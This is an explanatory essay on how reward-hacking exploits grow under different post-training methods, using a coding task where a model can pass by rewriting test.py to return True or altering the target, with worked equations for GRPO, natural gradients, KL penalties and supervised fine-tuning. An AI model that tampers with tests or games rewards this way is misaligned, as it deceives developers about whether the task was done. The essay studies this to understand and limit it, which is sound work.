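# How on-policy and off-policy training differ in amplifying rare rewarded behaviors

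## Exploits, shares and the ways a model is trained on samples

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to continue enormous quantities of existing text, then adjust it in a stage called post-training. Much of post-training uses samples, which are complete responses to prompts. These may come from people, another model or the model itself. In reinforcement learning, a program or a second model scores each response, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely.

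Some responses score highly without doing the task. Even if they are very rare at the start, reinforcement learning can turn them into most of what the model produces. Other ways of training on samples may not have this effect, depending on details that the usual terms, "on-policy" and "off-policy", tend to obscure.

### A solution that rewrites its own test

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) builds a small programming task around an arithmetic game. The model receives a few numbers and must reach a target by combining them with the four basic operations, using each number exactly once. With 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22, the expression 3 × 5 + 7 works. The file solution.py contains the problem, with a blank for the expression, and test.py contains the code that checks the answer. The model can edit both files, and the scoring program runs the model's version of the test on the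 model's version of the solution.

That last step is a loophole because a response can pass the test with a wrong expression. It can replace the body of test.py with a line that returns True, or change the target in solution.py to match the expression's value. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) uses the same environment, and its prompt requires the model to return test.py unchanged, so confusing instructions don't explain the exploits there.

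Khalifa and colleagues compute two rewards, or numerical scores, for each response. Training uses the proxy reward, which is 1 if the test passes and 0 otherwise, along with a small reward for correct formatting. The true reward is 1 only if the expression solves the original problem, and it is not used in training. They count a response as reward hacking if its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0.

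An exploit is a response that earns reward without doing the intended task. An honest success earns reward by doing the task, and a failure earns no reward. A response that solves the problem but still overwrites the test doesn't fit this scheme well. Both of its rewards are 1, so a count based on the two rewards includes it among the honest successes. A measured exploit rate can therefore understate how often a model tampers with its tests.

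Exploits also occur outside code. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, sort them by what they take advantage of: surface features such as length and flattery, shortcuts that skip the reasoning, a judge's blind spots, or the model's environment. Test rewriting belongs to the environment group. A conference paper, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, uses a coding environment, a medical chat that a model can exploit through flattery, and a biography task that it can exploit by inventing facts. The arithmetic game has a large advantage over the chat and biography tasks because its true reward is exact and takes almost no compute, whereas a person or a model has to judge whether an answer flatters.

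### The model as a policy

In reinforcement learning a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. A language model fits the definition in two ways. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, treat each token as an action and the prompt plus the text so far as the situation. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is then a product over its tokens:

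π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The other way is to treat the complete response as a single action. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes this as the usual approach when the whole response receives a single reward. It is also convenient for counting exploits.

The share of exploits on a prompt is the total probability that the policy gives to responses that are exploits. There are too many possible responses to add up, so researchers estimate the share by sampling, say, a thousand responses and counting the exploits. The result depends on the sampling settings. For example, a low temperature concentrates sampling on the most likely tokens, so it can give a different share from a high temperature with the same model.

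An exploit share averaged over many prompts doesn't show how the exploits are distributed among them. An average of 1% may mean that one response in a hundred is an exploit on every prompt, or that every response is an exploit on one prompt in a hundred and none are on the rest. These are very different starting points for the several training methods that compare responses to the same prompt with each other.

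### What "on-policy" refers to

Training is on-policy when it uses samples from the current version of the model, and off-policy when the samples come from anywhere else, such as an earlier version, another model, or people. Zhao and colleagues make the same distinction, and *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) expresses it in terms of distributions, where training updates a policy π using samples from a reference distribution μ that typically differs from π.

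Lambert notes that "on-policy" in the reinforcement learning literature refers to data from exactly the current form of the model, but that people who work on preference tuning also use the term for responses from the checkpoint at which the tuning started. Suppose a laboratory draws 10,000 responses from a checkpoint and then trains on them for a week. The data are on-policy only until the first update in the strict sense, but all week in the looser sense. Two papers can therefore correctly give the same dataset opposite labels.

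The terms "online" and "offline" do not reliably distinguish on-policy from off-policy training. Zhao and colleagues point out that in reinforcement learning these words usually describe whether data collection continues during training, not which model produced the data. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), mixes the two distinctions by using "online" for samples from the current model and "offline" for samples from the model at the start of training.

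### Three questions in place of one label

It is better to ask separately who generated the samples, how reward weights them, and whether anyone samples again after the model has changed.

*DeepSeekMath* offers a formula that makes the separation easy to see. It writes the update of supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling, preference optimization and reinforcement learning in one common form. Without the token-level detail, the form is:

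update = average over samples (x, y) of w(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x)

The term ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction to move the model's parameters to make response y more probable, and w is the weight on that term. A positive w makes the response more probable, a negative w makes it less probable, and a sample with w = 0 contributes nothing.

The source of the samples determines which samples the average covers, and how reward is used determines w. Repetition can be seen only across many updates, by whether the pool of samples changes with the model or stays fixed.

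The weights can all be equal, so that reward has no role after the data is chosen. They can be 1 for responses that pass a check and 0 for the rest. They can be positive for a preferred response and negative for a rejected one. Or they can be based on the advantage, which is a sample's reward minus a baseline, usually the average reward of comparable samples. GRPO averages over a group of responses to the same prompt. A response with a below-average reward then has a negative weight, so training makes it less likely.

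| Training regime | Who generated the samples | How reward weights them | Is sampling repeated after the model changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | People or another model, as a rule | Not at all; every example has weight 1 | No |
| One-round rejection sampling | The starting model | 1 if the response passes, 0 if not | No |
| Expert iteration | The model from the latest round | 1 if the response passes, 0 if not | Yes, once per round |
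| Offline preference optimization | The starting model or other models | Up for the preferred response, down for the rejected one | No |
| Online preference optimization | The current model or the one from the latest round | Up for the preferred response, down for the rejected one | Yes, every step or every round |
| Policy gradients | The current model | By advantage, positive or negative | Yes, every step or every few steps |

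Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate examples by predicting their tokens. Rejection sampling uses the same procedure but filters the examples first. As Lambert describes it, developers choose prompts and a reward model, generate completions from the starting checkpoint (10 to 30 or more per prompt in successful cases), rank them by reward, and fine-tune that checkpoint on the best ones. A pass-or-fail check can replace the reward model, as in *DeepSeekMath*. Expert iteration repeats the cycle with new completions from the newly trained model.

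Preference optimization trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. Its best-known method, direct preference optimization (DPO), widens the gap between the model's probability for the preferred response and its probability for the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. The pairs need not come from the model being trained. According to Lambert, the developers of two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, took the preferred responses from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a Qwen 3 model with 0.6 billion. Online versions generate new pairs during training. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), for example, each round samples from the policy that the previous round produced.

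Policy gradients are a family of reinforcement learning methods that includes proximal policy optimization (PPO), GRPO and REINFORCE, the oldest and simplest. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) fits reinforcement learning from human feedback and DPO into a single algorithm. One line of the algorithm obtains responses, either by having the model generate new ones or by reading them from a fixed dataset.

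There are no sharp boundaries between the methods in the table. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) classifies repeated filtering as on-policy sampling, although such methods take many update steps on each batch before drawing another. PPO also reuses its samples for several updates, but fewer than these methods do. Expert iteration with only one update step per round is a policy gradient with weights of 1 and 0. *DeepSeekMath* tests a very similar method, which it calls online rejection sampling fine-tuning.

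Experiments can also vary one property of training while holding another fixed. *RL's Razor* (2025) compares four methods that differ in whether they train on-policy or offline and whether they use negative examples. GRPO uses fresh samples with negative examples, "1–0 Reinforce" uses fresh samples without them, SimPO (a relative of DPO) uses fixed data with them, and supervised fine-tuning uses fixed data without them. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) isolates the effect of repeated sampling more directly. Its "Self-SFT" fine-tunes a model on responses drawn once from the model's initial version, while its reinforcement learning runs draw new responses at every step. Both papers measure how much a model forgets of its other abilities and do not count exploits, so their designs could be reused to study exploits, but their results do not show how these methods affect them.

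### How a share can move

Write p₀ for the share of exploits before training.

Compounding is growth in which a larger share of exploits among the samples leads to more exploits being reinforced, which increases the share again. If the share doubled each round, it would go from 1% to 2%, then 4%, then 8%. It could not keep doubling because it cannot exceed 100%, but early in a run, the growth in each round is roughly proportional to the share at the start of that round.

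A one-time multiplication changes the share from p₀ to k × p₀ for some factor k. With k = 3, a share of 1% becomes 3%, and more passes over the same data leave it there because the data doesn't change in response to the new share.

If training runs long enough to fit the data, the model reproduces the frequency of exploits in the data, regardless of its starting share p₀. If 5% of the examples are exploits, the model's share moves toward 5%, whether it began at 1% or 20%.

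Distinguishing these patterns requires several measurements during a training run, or several runs that start from different shares. One measurement before training and one after are not enough, because a rise from 1% to 5% is compatible with every pattern.

### Three prompts to calculate with

Suppose that a model answers a prompt a great many times, and that its responses divide as follows before training. Failures always earn 0.

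| | Exploits | Honest successes | Failures | Reward for an exploit | Reward for an honest success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 1% | 29% | 70% | 1 | 1 |
| Case B | 1% | 0% | 99% | 1 | none occur |
| Case C | 1% | 29% | 70% | 1 | 0.8 |

Case A is a problem of medium difficulty with a pass-or-fail test. The model solves it fairly often and occasionally overwrites the test instead. It receives the same reward either way.

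In Case B, the model cannot solve the problem, so only an exploit ever earns a reward. Such cases do occur. Khalifa and colleagues saw o4-mini, the OpenAI model that wrote their training examples, occasionally cheat when it could not find a correct solution.

In Case C, the exploit earns a slightly higher reward than an honest solution. For example, if the reward is the fraction of tests passed, an honest solution might pass four out of five, while a response that overwrites the tests passes them all. A length penalty could have the same effect if honest solutions are longer.

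The percentages are invented, though 1% is close to the 1.2% share of exploits that Khalifa and colleagues found among the o4-mini solutions they kept for training. The cases also reduce the policy on each prompt to three probabilities, one each for exploits, honest successes and failures. In a real model, each of these categories covers a huge number of token sequences, and the same parameters produce the sequences for every prompt. An update on a Case B prompt can therefore change the share of exploits on a Case A prompt, an effect the calculations omit because they treat each prompt separately.

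## Policy gradients on the model's own samples

Policy gradient methods train on samples from the current model. When an exploit is rewarded, the model produces it more often, so it is reinforced more often, and its share of the samples compounds, at least at first. How fast the share grows depends on how the algorithm turns a reward into a change in probability, and its final level depends on what else earns reward on the same prompt.

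### One update, step by step

In Case B, the model cannot solve the prompts, and 1% of its responses are exploits. If training samples 1,600 responses to these prompts, about 16 overwrite the test and score 1. The other 1,584 score 0, so the average reward is 0.01. Subtracting that baseline gives each exploit an advantage of 0.99 and each failure an advantage of −0.01. The update makes exploits more probable and failures slightly less probable.

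The next 1,600 responses come from the updated model. If its share of exploits is now 1.1%, about 18 of them are exploits instead of 16, and the upward push on the probability of exploits is about a tenth stronger.

The baseline rises with the share of exploits. An exploit's advantage is only 0.5 at a share of 50% and 0.01 at 99%, so the share grows more slowly once exploits are common.

### Logistic growth under a natural gradient

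An equation for the share needs a rule for how far a given advantage moves a probability. The easiest rule to work with is the natural gradient, which measures the size of an update by how much the policy's probabilities change. (An ordinary gradient measures it by how far the parameters move.) Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, connect it to a simple procedure: multiply the probability of each response by exp(η × advantage), where η is the learning rate, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. When η is small, the share p of exploits changes as follows:

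dp/dt = p × (r_exploit − r̄)

Here r_exploit is the reward for an exploit, r̄ is the model's average reward on the prompt, and t is the learning rate times the number of updates. Biologists call this the replicator equation, in which a type spreads if its fitness is above the population's average.

In Case B only exploits earn any reward, so the average reward equals p and the equation becomes dp/dt = p(1 − p), which is logistic growth. The odds of an exploit, p/(1 − p), multiply by e (about 2.72) in every unit of time. They start at 1 to 99 and reach 1 to 1 after ln 99, or 4.6 units, which is 46 updates at a learning rate of 0.1. If exploits start at 0.1% instead of 1%, reaching even odds takes 69 updates, so making them ten times rarer adds only 23 updates.

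All times and shares for Cases A, B and C, including these, are calculated from the equations, not measured in training runs.

### Slower starts under ordinary gradients

A softmax policy gives each kind of response a score, called a logit, and makes its probability proportional to e raised to that score. Plain gradient ascent in Case B raises the exploit's logit at a rate of p(1 − p). While exploits are rare, this is close to p, because only a share p of the samples pushes the logit up. Converting the logit change to a probability change multiplies it by p(1 − p) again, so the share grows at a rate of p²(1 − p)², or roughly p² at the start. The natural gradient cancels one of these two factors, so rarity slows growth much less under it.

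GRPO partly cancels this effect. It subtracts the average reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which for a pass-or-fail reward is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of success. The resulting advantage of a success is √((1 − p)/p) (Mroueh, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*). In Case B, that is 9.95 at a share of 1% and 31.6 at 0.1%, so rarer successes get larger weights. Growth is then p^1.5(1 − p)^1.5, as Rad and colleagues also derive for GRPO with an error-free grader.

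*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) derives the same difference from the objective each algorithm maximizes. Plain REINFORCE maximizes the probability of success, p, while GRPO maximizes something close to arcsin(√p). That function's slope is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), so it is very steep when p is near zero.

| Update | Growth of the share in Case B | Time to one half from 1% | Time to one half from 0.1% | Ratio of the two times |
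|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gradient | p(1 − p) | 4.6 | 6.9 | 1.5 |
| Plain softmax gradient | p²(1 − p)² | 108 | 1,013 | 9.4 |
| Plain gradient divided by the standard deviation | p^1.5(1 − p)^1.5 | 19.7 | 63.2 | 3.2 |

Only the last column is comparable across rows, because each algorithm needs its own learning rate. If growth were proportional to p² until p reached one half, the plain gradient's ratio would be 10.2.

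The shapes of the curves differ too. Under the plain gradient, the exploit's rise from 1% to 2% takes almost half of the total time to reach 50%, compared with 15% under the natural gradient. The plain gradient's curve therefore looks flat for most of the run and then turns up sharply, even though the same equation governs all of it. Someone who checks only the first half of such a run could conclude that the exploit isn't growing.

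No language model follows any of these equations exactly, because a model has billions of parameters that produce tokens, with no separate logit for "exploit", and its optimizer rescales the gradients. The three rows give a plausible range for the exponent, but its value in a real run has to be measured.

### What a group of sixteen can hold

The exponent of 1.5 applies when GRPO uses the true average and standard deviation of the reward for each prompt. In practice, it estimates both from one group of responses, often a small one. If exploits make up 1% of responses, a group of 16 contains at least one with probability 1 − 0.99^16, or 14.9%. In Case B, the other 85.1% of groups contain only failures. The rewards within each of these groups are equal, so the advantages are zero and the group contributes nothing to the policy gradient.

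When a group contains a single exploit, the average reward is 1/16 and the standard deviation is √15/16. The exploit's advantage is therefore √15, or 3.87, well below the 9.95 given by the formula for an infinitely large group. The advantage is still 3.87 when the true share is 0.1%, because the group still contains one exploit. In a group of size G, a lone success has an advantage of at most √(G − 1), however rare it is.

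| Group size | Chance of at least one exploit at 1% | Chance at 0.1% | Advantage of a lone exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.7% | 0.8% | 2.65 |
| 16 | 14.9% | 1.6% | 3.87 |
| 64 | 47.4% | 6.2% | 7.94 |

When exploits are much rarer than one per group, normalization multiplies the plain gradient by a constant, and the exploit share p again grows at a rate proportional to p squared. With the update averaged over all possible groups of 16, solving the equation again gives about an eightfold increase in the time p takes to reach one half when its starting value falls from 1% to 0.1%. With infinitely large groups, the increase is 3.2-fold.

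Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization*, write that groups without a success are common in the early and middle stages of training, and that the small groups people use to save compute make them more common. They see this as wasting information about mistakes. It also means that when the model can't solve a problem, an honest attempt teaches it nothing unless an exploit appears in the same group, in which case training makes honest attempts less likely.

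Some training code discards these empty groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full of groups with mixed rewards. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) does this to use updates more efficiently. On Case B prompts, every surviving group contains an exploit, so the average push on the exploit's logit is nearly the same at an exploit rate of 0.1% as at 1%, and growth per update becomes logistic, as under the natural gradient. Rarer exploits require more sampling instead, since about one group in 7 survives at 1% and about one in 63 at 0.1%. A chart with updates on its horizontal axis would not show this extra sampling.

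Rad and colleagues compare the noise from finite groups to genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene is in a small population, and find that its typical size shrinks with group size G as 1/√G. Two runs with the same model and prompts can therefore have quite different onsets because one happened to draw an exploit early. In their equations, a behavior whose share is exactly zero stays at zero, since there is nothing to reinforce. In practice, a behavior too rare to appear in any sample for a prompt also goes unreinforced on that prompt.

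### When honest solutions earn the same reward

Case A adds honest successes, which initially make up 29% of responses and earn the same reward of 1 as the exploits. Under a natural gradient, the ratio of two kinds of response changes only if their rewards differ, so the ratio of exploits to honest successes stays at 1 to 29. Both become more common as failures become rarer. When no failures remain, exploits make up 1/30 of responses, or 3.3%, and their share stops growing.

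The plain gradient gives a different result. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show that the ratio of two outcomes i and j moves as

d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

where a is the advantage. If the advantages are equal and positive, the commoner outcome pulls ahead. In Case A the exploit's share creeps up from 1% to about 1.1% while failures are still plentiful, and then falls. By the time honest successes reach 95%, it is down to about 0.5%. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the speed of this but not the path, because it rescales the push on every logit by the same factor.

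The collapse onto one outcome depends on the optimization algorithm. Sinha and colleagues claim it doesn't, but their proof assumes gradient ascent on softmax logits. Under a natural gradient, the ratio between the probabilities of two equally rewarded outcomes stays constant throughout training.

Experiments roughly match what the plain gradient predicts, which is that training usually amplifies the rewarded behavior that was already more common. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, trained a model with 3 billion parameters to answer with either "1" or "2", with a reward of 1 for both. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up giving a single answer. In most of those runs the answer was "1", which the model had favored before training.

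He and colleagues found something similar in theorem proving, where they sampled 32 proofs per problem and graded them with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. They ranked the correct proofs of each theorem by their probability under the starting model and found that GRPO usually made the common ones more probable but almost never the rarest. The trained model did better than the starting model with a few attempts per theorem but worse with hundreds. They attribute this to the optimizer, since the GRPO objective itself does not favor common proofs. *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for a toy model of reasoning as a path through a tree. With enough training, REINFORCE, PPO, GRPO and a form of rejection sampling all push the probability of the rare valid paths toward zero, unless something such as a penalty for moving away from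 the starting model prevents it.

None of these experiments contained an exploit, but they suggest that a rare exploit on a problem the model already solves well is more likely to fade than to become dominant.

The result in Case A depends on what counts as one response. Suppose the honest successes, 29% of samples, are a hundred different solutions at 0.29% each, while every exploit is the same line that returns True. If each distinct response has its own logit, the exploit is the most common single success and the plain gradient favors it. Rad and colleagues group responses into "reasoning modes" and find that the rewarded mode with the highest starting probability comes to dominate. But the boundaries between modes depend on the network and can't be determined by counting exploits and honest successes. I expect exploits to be more uniform than honest work in many environments, which would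 make Case A less safe than it looks.

Remedies for lost variety need care for the same reason. Sinha et al. divide each reward by the probability of the outcome, which makes outcomes settle at probabilities proportional to their rewards. If "exploit" and "honest success" are the two rewarded outcomes in Case A, this would raise the exploit from 1% to 50%. He et al. instead reduce the reward for a correct proof by up to a quarter, with larger reductions for more probable proofs. This is harmless in their setting because Lean accepts only valid proofs. If the model could overwrite the test, the same method would give the rare exploit a higher reward than the common honest solution and turn Case A into Case C.

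Work on unreliable graders may be less reassuring than it seems. Rad and colleagues use J, the rate at which the grader accepts correct responses minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. If J is positive, the total share of wrong responses shrinks toward zero, and grader errors only slow this decline. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a preregistered experiment with test suites that accept some wrong programs, is consistent with this result. In three model families, the wrongly accepted programs did not become more common, and they became slightly rarer in one.

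But J can change during training. In Case A, 71% of responses are wrong at the start and 1 in 71 of those is an exploit, so the grader accepts only 1.4% of wrong responses and J is 0.986. As the other wrong responses disappear, exploits make up a larger share of those that remain. Once only exploits remain, the grader accepts every wrong response and J is zero. Under a natural gradient, exploits rise from 1% to 3.3% of all responses, but the total share of wrong responses falls from 71% to 3.3%, so accuracy improves throughout. Rad and colleagues note that the acceptance rates may drift during training, and say that their equation gives the direction at each moment.

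### When the exploit pays slightly more

In Case C the exploit earns 1 and an honest success earns 0.8. Under a natural gradient, the ratio of exploits to honest successes grows as e^(0.2t). It starts at 1 to 29 and reaches 1 to 1 after (ln 29)/0.2, or 16.8 units of time. That is nearly four times as long as in Case B, and much of the run looks healthy. After 5 units the model solves the problem honestly 88% of the time and exploits it 8% of the time. After 10 units it exploits the problem 20% of the time, and exploits keep growing until they replace the honest solutions.

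The plain gradient delays this considerably. Honest successes start out 29 times as common as exploits, which outweighs their lower reward, so they pull further ahead. The exploit starts to gain on them only when failures, which start out 70 times as common as exploits, have become about half as common. A run may well end before that point, and its developers would have no reason to suspect that the reward favored cheating.

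GRPO divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, so a small difference in reward can count as much as a large one. In a group of 16 with 15 honest solutions at 0.8 and one exploit at 1, the exploit's advantage is 3.87. It would be the same if the other 15 had scored 0 or 0.99. Once a model solves a problem reliably, even a tiny bonus for passing one more test or for a shorter answer can therefore push it toward the exploit as strongly as a large bonus would.

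### The limit set by a reference penalty

Many runs subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model at the start of training. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the model's own responses, of the logarithm of their probability under the current policy divided by their probability under the reference. GX-Chen and colleagues analyze the policy that maximizes this objective:

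π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / ζ

Here R(y) is the reward for response y, and ζ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The exploit can still grow under the penalty, but the penalty limits its odds. In Case B, they can rise from 1/99 to at most e^(1/β)/99.

The same formula gives the exploit's share at time t = 1/β under a natural gradient without a penalty, so a penalty stops the exploit's growth at that share. In Case B, the exploit's share stops growing at 6.9% with β = 0.5, at 50% with β = 0.218, and at 99.6% with β = 0.1.

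Penalties used in practice are weak by this standard. He and colleagues use 0.02 in their default run and 0.1 in the others, and GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as common. At these values, the ceiling in Case B is so close to 100% that it barely matters, although the penalty may still slow the exploit's rise toward it.

In Case A, the penalty leaves the ratio of exploits to honest successes at 1 to 29 for every β, and the exploit rate ends between 1% and 3.3%. The runs with "1" and "2" had this kind of penalty and should have kept both answers at the optimum. They mostly didn't, so calculating the optimum is a poor way to predict where training ends up.

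The exact value of β matters most in Case C. According to GX-Chen and colleagues, a rarer, higher-reward response becomes as probable as a more common one when β equals the difference in reward divided by the difference in log-probability under the reference. For Case C, that is 0.2/ln 29, or about 0.06. The exploit stops at 20% with β = 0.1, but ends up about 760 times as common as honest successes with β = 0.02.

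### Mroueh's recursion

GRPO combines a penalty with normalized rewards, and normalization raises the ceiling. Mroueh works out the combination for pass-or-fail rewards. Write p_ref for the starting probability of success and pₙ for the probability after round n:

pₙ = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p_ref)/p_ref) × exp(−1/(β√(pₙ₋₁(1 − pₙ₋₁) + ε))))

The constant ε is small and prevents division by zero. In Case B every success is an exploit, so p is the exploit's share.

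The derivation makes strong assumptions. It leaves out clipping, which GRPO normally uses to limit how far an update can improve the objective by changing a response's probability. It uses the true average and variance in each round, as if groups were infinitely large. It also assumes that each round finds the exact best policy among all possible policies, so a round is far more than one gradient step.

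A fixed point is a value that the recursion returns unchanged. Mroueh proves that every fixed point is above the starting probability, as long as the starting probability is neither 0 nor 1. There can be several fixed points, and there is almost always one near 1. If ε is negligible, the recursion settles near a fixed point p* when it starts close enough to p* and β is greater than |1 − 2p*| / (2√(p*(1 − p*))).

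With a starting share of 1% and β = 5, the exploit's share moves to 7.0%, 2.2%, 3.8% and 2.8% over successive rounds, and settles at 3.1%. It swings because the normalized reward for a success is large when successes are rare and shrinks as they become more common, while the pull toward the reference stays the same. Without normalization, the same β would hold the share at 1.2%. With β = 0.5, the share can reach at most 6.9% without normalization, but jumps to almost 100% in one round with it. Some combinations of starting share and β never settle. For example, starting from 0.1% with β = 5, the share jumps to 36% and falls back to about 0.15% a round later.

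Mroueh tested the theory on grade-school math problems with a half-billion-parameter model, groups of 16 and β = 0.1. The average success rate rose from 21% to 37.5%. The rate climbed quickly to 100% on some problems, oscillated on others, and hardly moved where it started at zero. This behavior generally fits the theory, but the theory's recursion predicts faster improvement, with a problem's success rate rising from 1% to practically 100% in a single round at β = 0.1. The recursion is therefore a better guide to where a success rate can settle than to when it gets there.

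### Spread from hard prompts to easy ones

The calculations so far leave out the effect that training on one prompt has on the others. To first order, an update changes the log-probability of response y to prompt x by

η × average over samples (x′, y′) of w(x′, y′) × [∇ log π(y | x) · ∇ log π(y′ | x′)]

The weight w is the advantage, as before. The product in brackets measures overlap. It is positive if the parameter change that makes y′ more likely on prompt x′ also makes y more likely on prompt x. The equations for single prompts amount to setting this product to zero whenever the prompts differ.

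Exploits probably carry over between problems to a meaningful degree, because the line that makes test.py return True is almost identical on every problem. The expression that solves one set of numbers is useless for the next, but arithmetic skill does carry over, so honest successes also reinforce one another. Whether exploits or arithmetic skill carry over more has to be measured, and the answer will differ between tasks.

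If all prompts share one term in the exploit's logit and nothing else changes, raising that term by ln 29, or about 3.4, increases the exploit's probability from 1% to 22.7% on both Case A and Case B prompts. Exploits are then as common as honest successes on Case A prompts. The 3.3% ceiling in Case A depended on the two kinds of success growing in proportion, and hard prompts can change their ratio because only exploits succeed there.

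With a pass-or-fail reward, an exploit scores 1 and the average can't exceed 1, so its advantage is never negative, even on easy prompts. When every response to a prompt passes, all the advantages are zero. The exploit's share on easy prompts can therefore fall only if honest successes grow faster. Adding more easy problems to a training set may dilute the effect of the hard ones without reversing it.

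*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) studies graders whose errors follow a pattern, such as accepting any answer with a particular keyword. If the pattern is easy to learn and conflicts with the real task, the true reward can rise early in training and then fall. The leaky test suites may have done so little damage because their holes differed from one programming task to the next, so the model had less of a shared trick to learn.

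The changing baseline helps to explain the fall. On a hard prompt, a failed honest attempt has an advantage of −0.01 before normalization when exploits make up 1% of samples, and −0.9 when they make up 90%. Training then strongly penalizes attempts that might eventually have led to a real solution. Because the parameters are shared, this can also weaken honest work on problems that the model used to solve.

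## Supervised fine-tuning on fixed examples

Supervised fine-tuning lacks the feedback loop of policy gradients because its examples stay the same as the model changes. A short derivation suggests that the trained model will produce exploits as often as they appear in the data, but real runs depart from this prediction in ways that matter for anyone trying to clean a dataset.

### Where the push vanishes

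Supervised fine-tuning minimizes the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log π(y | x) over the examples. Suppose that a fraction q of the examples are exploits and the rest are honest successes, and that the model produces an exploit with probability p. The log-odds of an exploit are ln(p/(1 − p)). A gradient step on an exploit example raises the log-odds in proportion to 1 − p, and a step on an honest example lowers them in proportion to p. The average push is therefore

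q × (1 − p) − (1 − q) × p = q − p

If 5% of the training examples are exploits, the average push per example on the log-odds of exploiting is +0.04 for a model that starts with a 1% exploit rate and −0.15 for one that starts at 20%. When the model's rate is 5%, a hundred examples contain 5 exploits that each push the log-odds up by 0.95 and 95 honest successes that each push them down by 0.05. Both totals are 4.75, so the model's exploit rate stops changing.

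With more than two kinds of response, each kind's logit also moves at a rate of qᵢ − pᵢ, its frequency in the data minus its probability under the model. Supervised fine-tuning therefore differs greatly from policy gradients on Case B prompts, where the model never produces an honest solution for policy gradients to reinforce. If another model or a person supplies honest solutions, supervised fine-tuning raises their probability.

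Every epoch, or pass over the data, contains the same 5% of exploits because nothing the model writes enters the dataset, so the target stays fixed. More epochs bring p closer to q, and a run that stops early leaves p between its starting value and q.

### A steep rise without feedback

While p is far below q, the push stays close to q, so the log-odds rise at a nearly constant rate. Each fixed increase in log-odds multiplies a small probability by a nearly constant factor, so the share doubles at regular intervals. Early in the run this looks just like compounding, but the supply of exploits here is constant.

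EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, fine-tuned OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on exploits of flawed code-checking programs. The exploit rate rose from 0.03% at the first checkpoint to 1.1% at the 25th, then to 6.6%, 35% and finally 61%. Someone who saw only this curve might well attribute it to reinforcement learning. EleutherAI's post gives conflicting accounts of which exploits were in the training data, so the curve can't show whether the model was learning those exploits or generalizing to others.

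A behavior's initial rarity matters much less under supervised fine-tuning than under policy gradients. With a plain gradient and q = 5%, the equation shows that reaching a share of 4.5% takes 1.7 times as long when the starting share falls from 1% to 0.1%. In Case B, the plain policy gradient took 9.4 times as long to reach one half. An exploit too rare to appear in any of the model's own samples can still grow under supervised fine-tuning, because the dataset provides it.

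### Low temperatures

The fixed point describes the model's probabilities, which match its behavior only when it samples at a temperature of 1. A temperature T divides the log-odds of a two-way choice by T. Anything above one half moves toward certainty and anything below it moves toward zero:

| Exploit share at temperature 1 | At temperature 0.5 | At temperature 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | under 0.0001% |
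| 40% | 30.8% | 11.6% |
| 60% | 69.2% | 88.4% |
| 90% | 98.8% | over 99.9% |

At a low sampling temperature, a model that has matched a 60% exploit rate in its training data will therefore appear to exploit almost every time, and one that has matched a 5% rate will appear not to exploit.

The table treats the choice as a single step, but language models apply the temperature to each token. If exploits all start the same way and honest solutions don't, a low temperature can favor a rare exploit. Suppose exploits make up 5% of responses and share one first token, while the other 95% is spread evenly over 40 different first tokens, each with a probability of about 2.4%. At a temperature of 0.5, the exploit's share doubles to 10%. At zero, where the model always picks the most likely token, every response is an exploit.

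### Memorization

A fine-tuning dataset usually contains one response per prompt, so the exploit rate on any single prompt is either 0% or 100%. A figure like 5% is an average over the whole dataset. Training leads the model to exploit 5% of the time on every prompt only if the model does not distinguish between the prompts.

For parameters that affect all prompts alike, the gradients from exploit and honest examples cancel when the model's exploit rate p equals the exploits' share q of the dataset. Parameters that respond to the details of one prompt get gradients only from that prompt, and nothing cancels them. When q is 5%, a model that treats all prompts alike can reach a cross-entropy of about 0.20 at best on the choice between an exploit and an honest solution. By memorizing which response goes with each prompt, it can bring this close to zero. Repeated epochs therefore don't change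 the average target, but they can train the model toward a different target for each prompt.

A model that has memorized all 2,000 examples produces exploits almost every time on 100 of the training prompts and almost never on the other 1,900, so its average over all the training prompts is still 5%. On new prompts, its exploit rate depends on which training prompts they resemble, and the frequency of exploits in the data no longer predicts it.

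### Exploits tied to a context

A model can learn to treat prompts differently without memorizing each one. If the prompts that lead to exploits in the data share a recognizable feature, the model can learn to produce exploits when that feature is present. Training then pushes its exploit rate on those prompts toward the frequency of exploits among the training examples with that feature.

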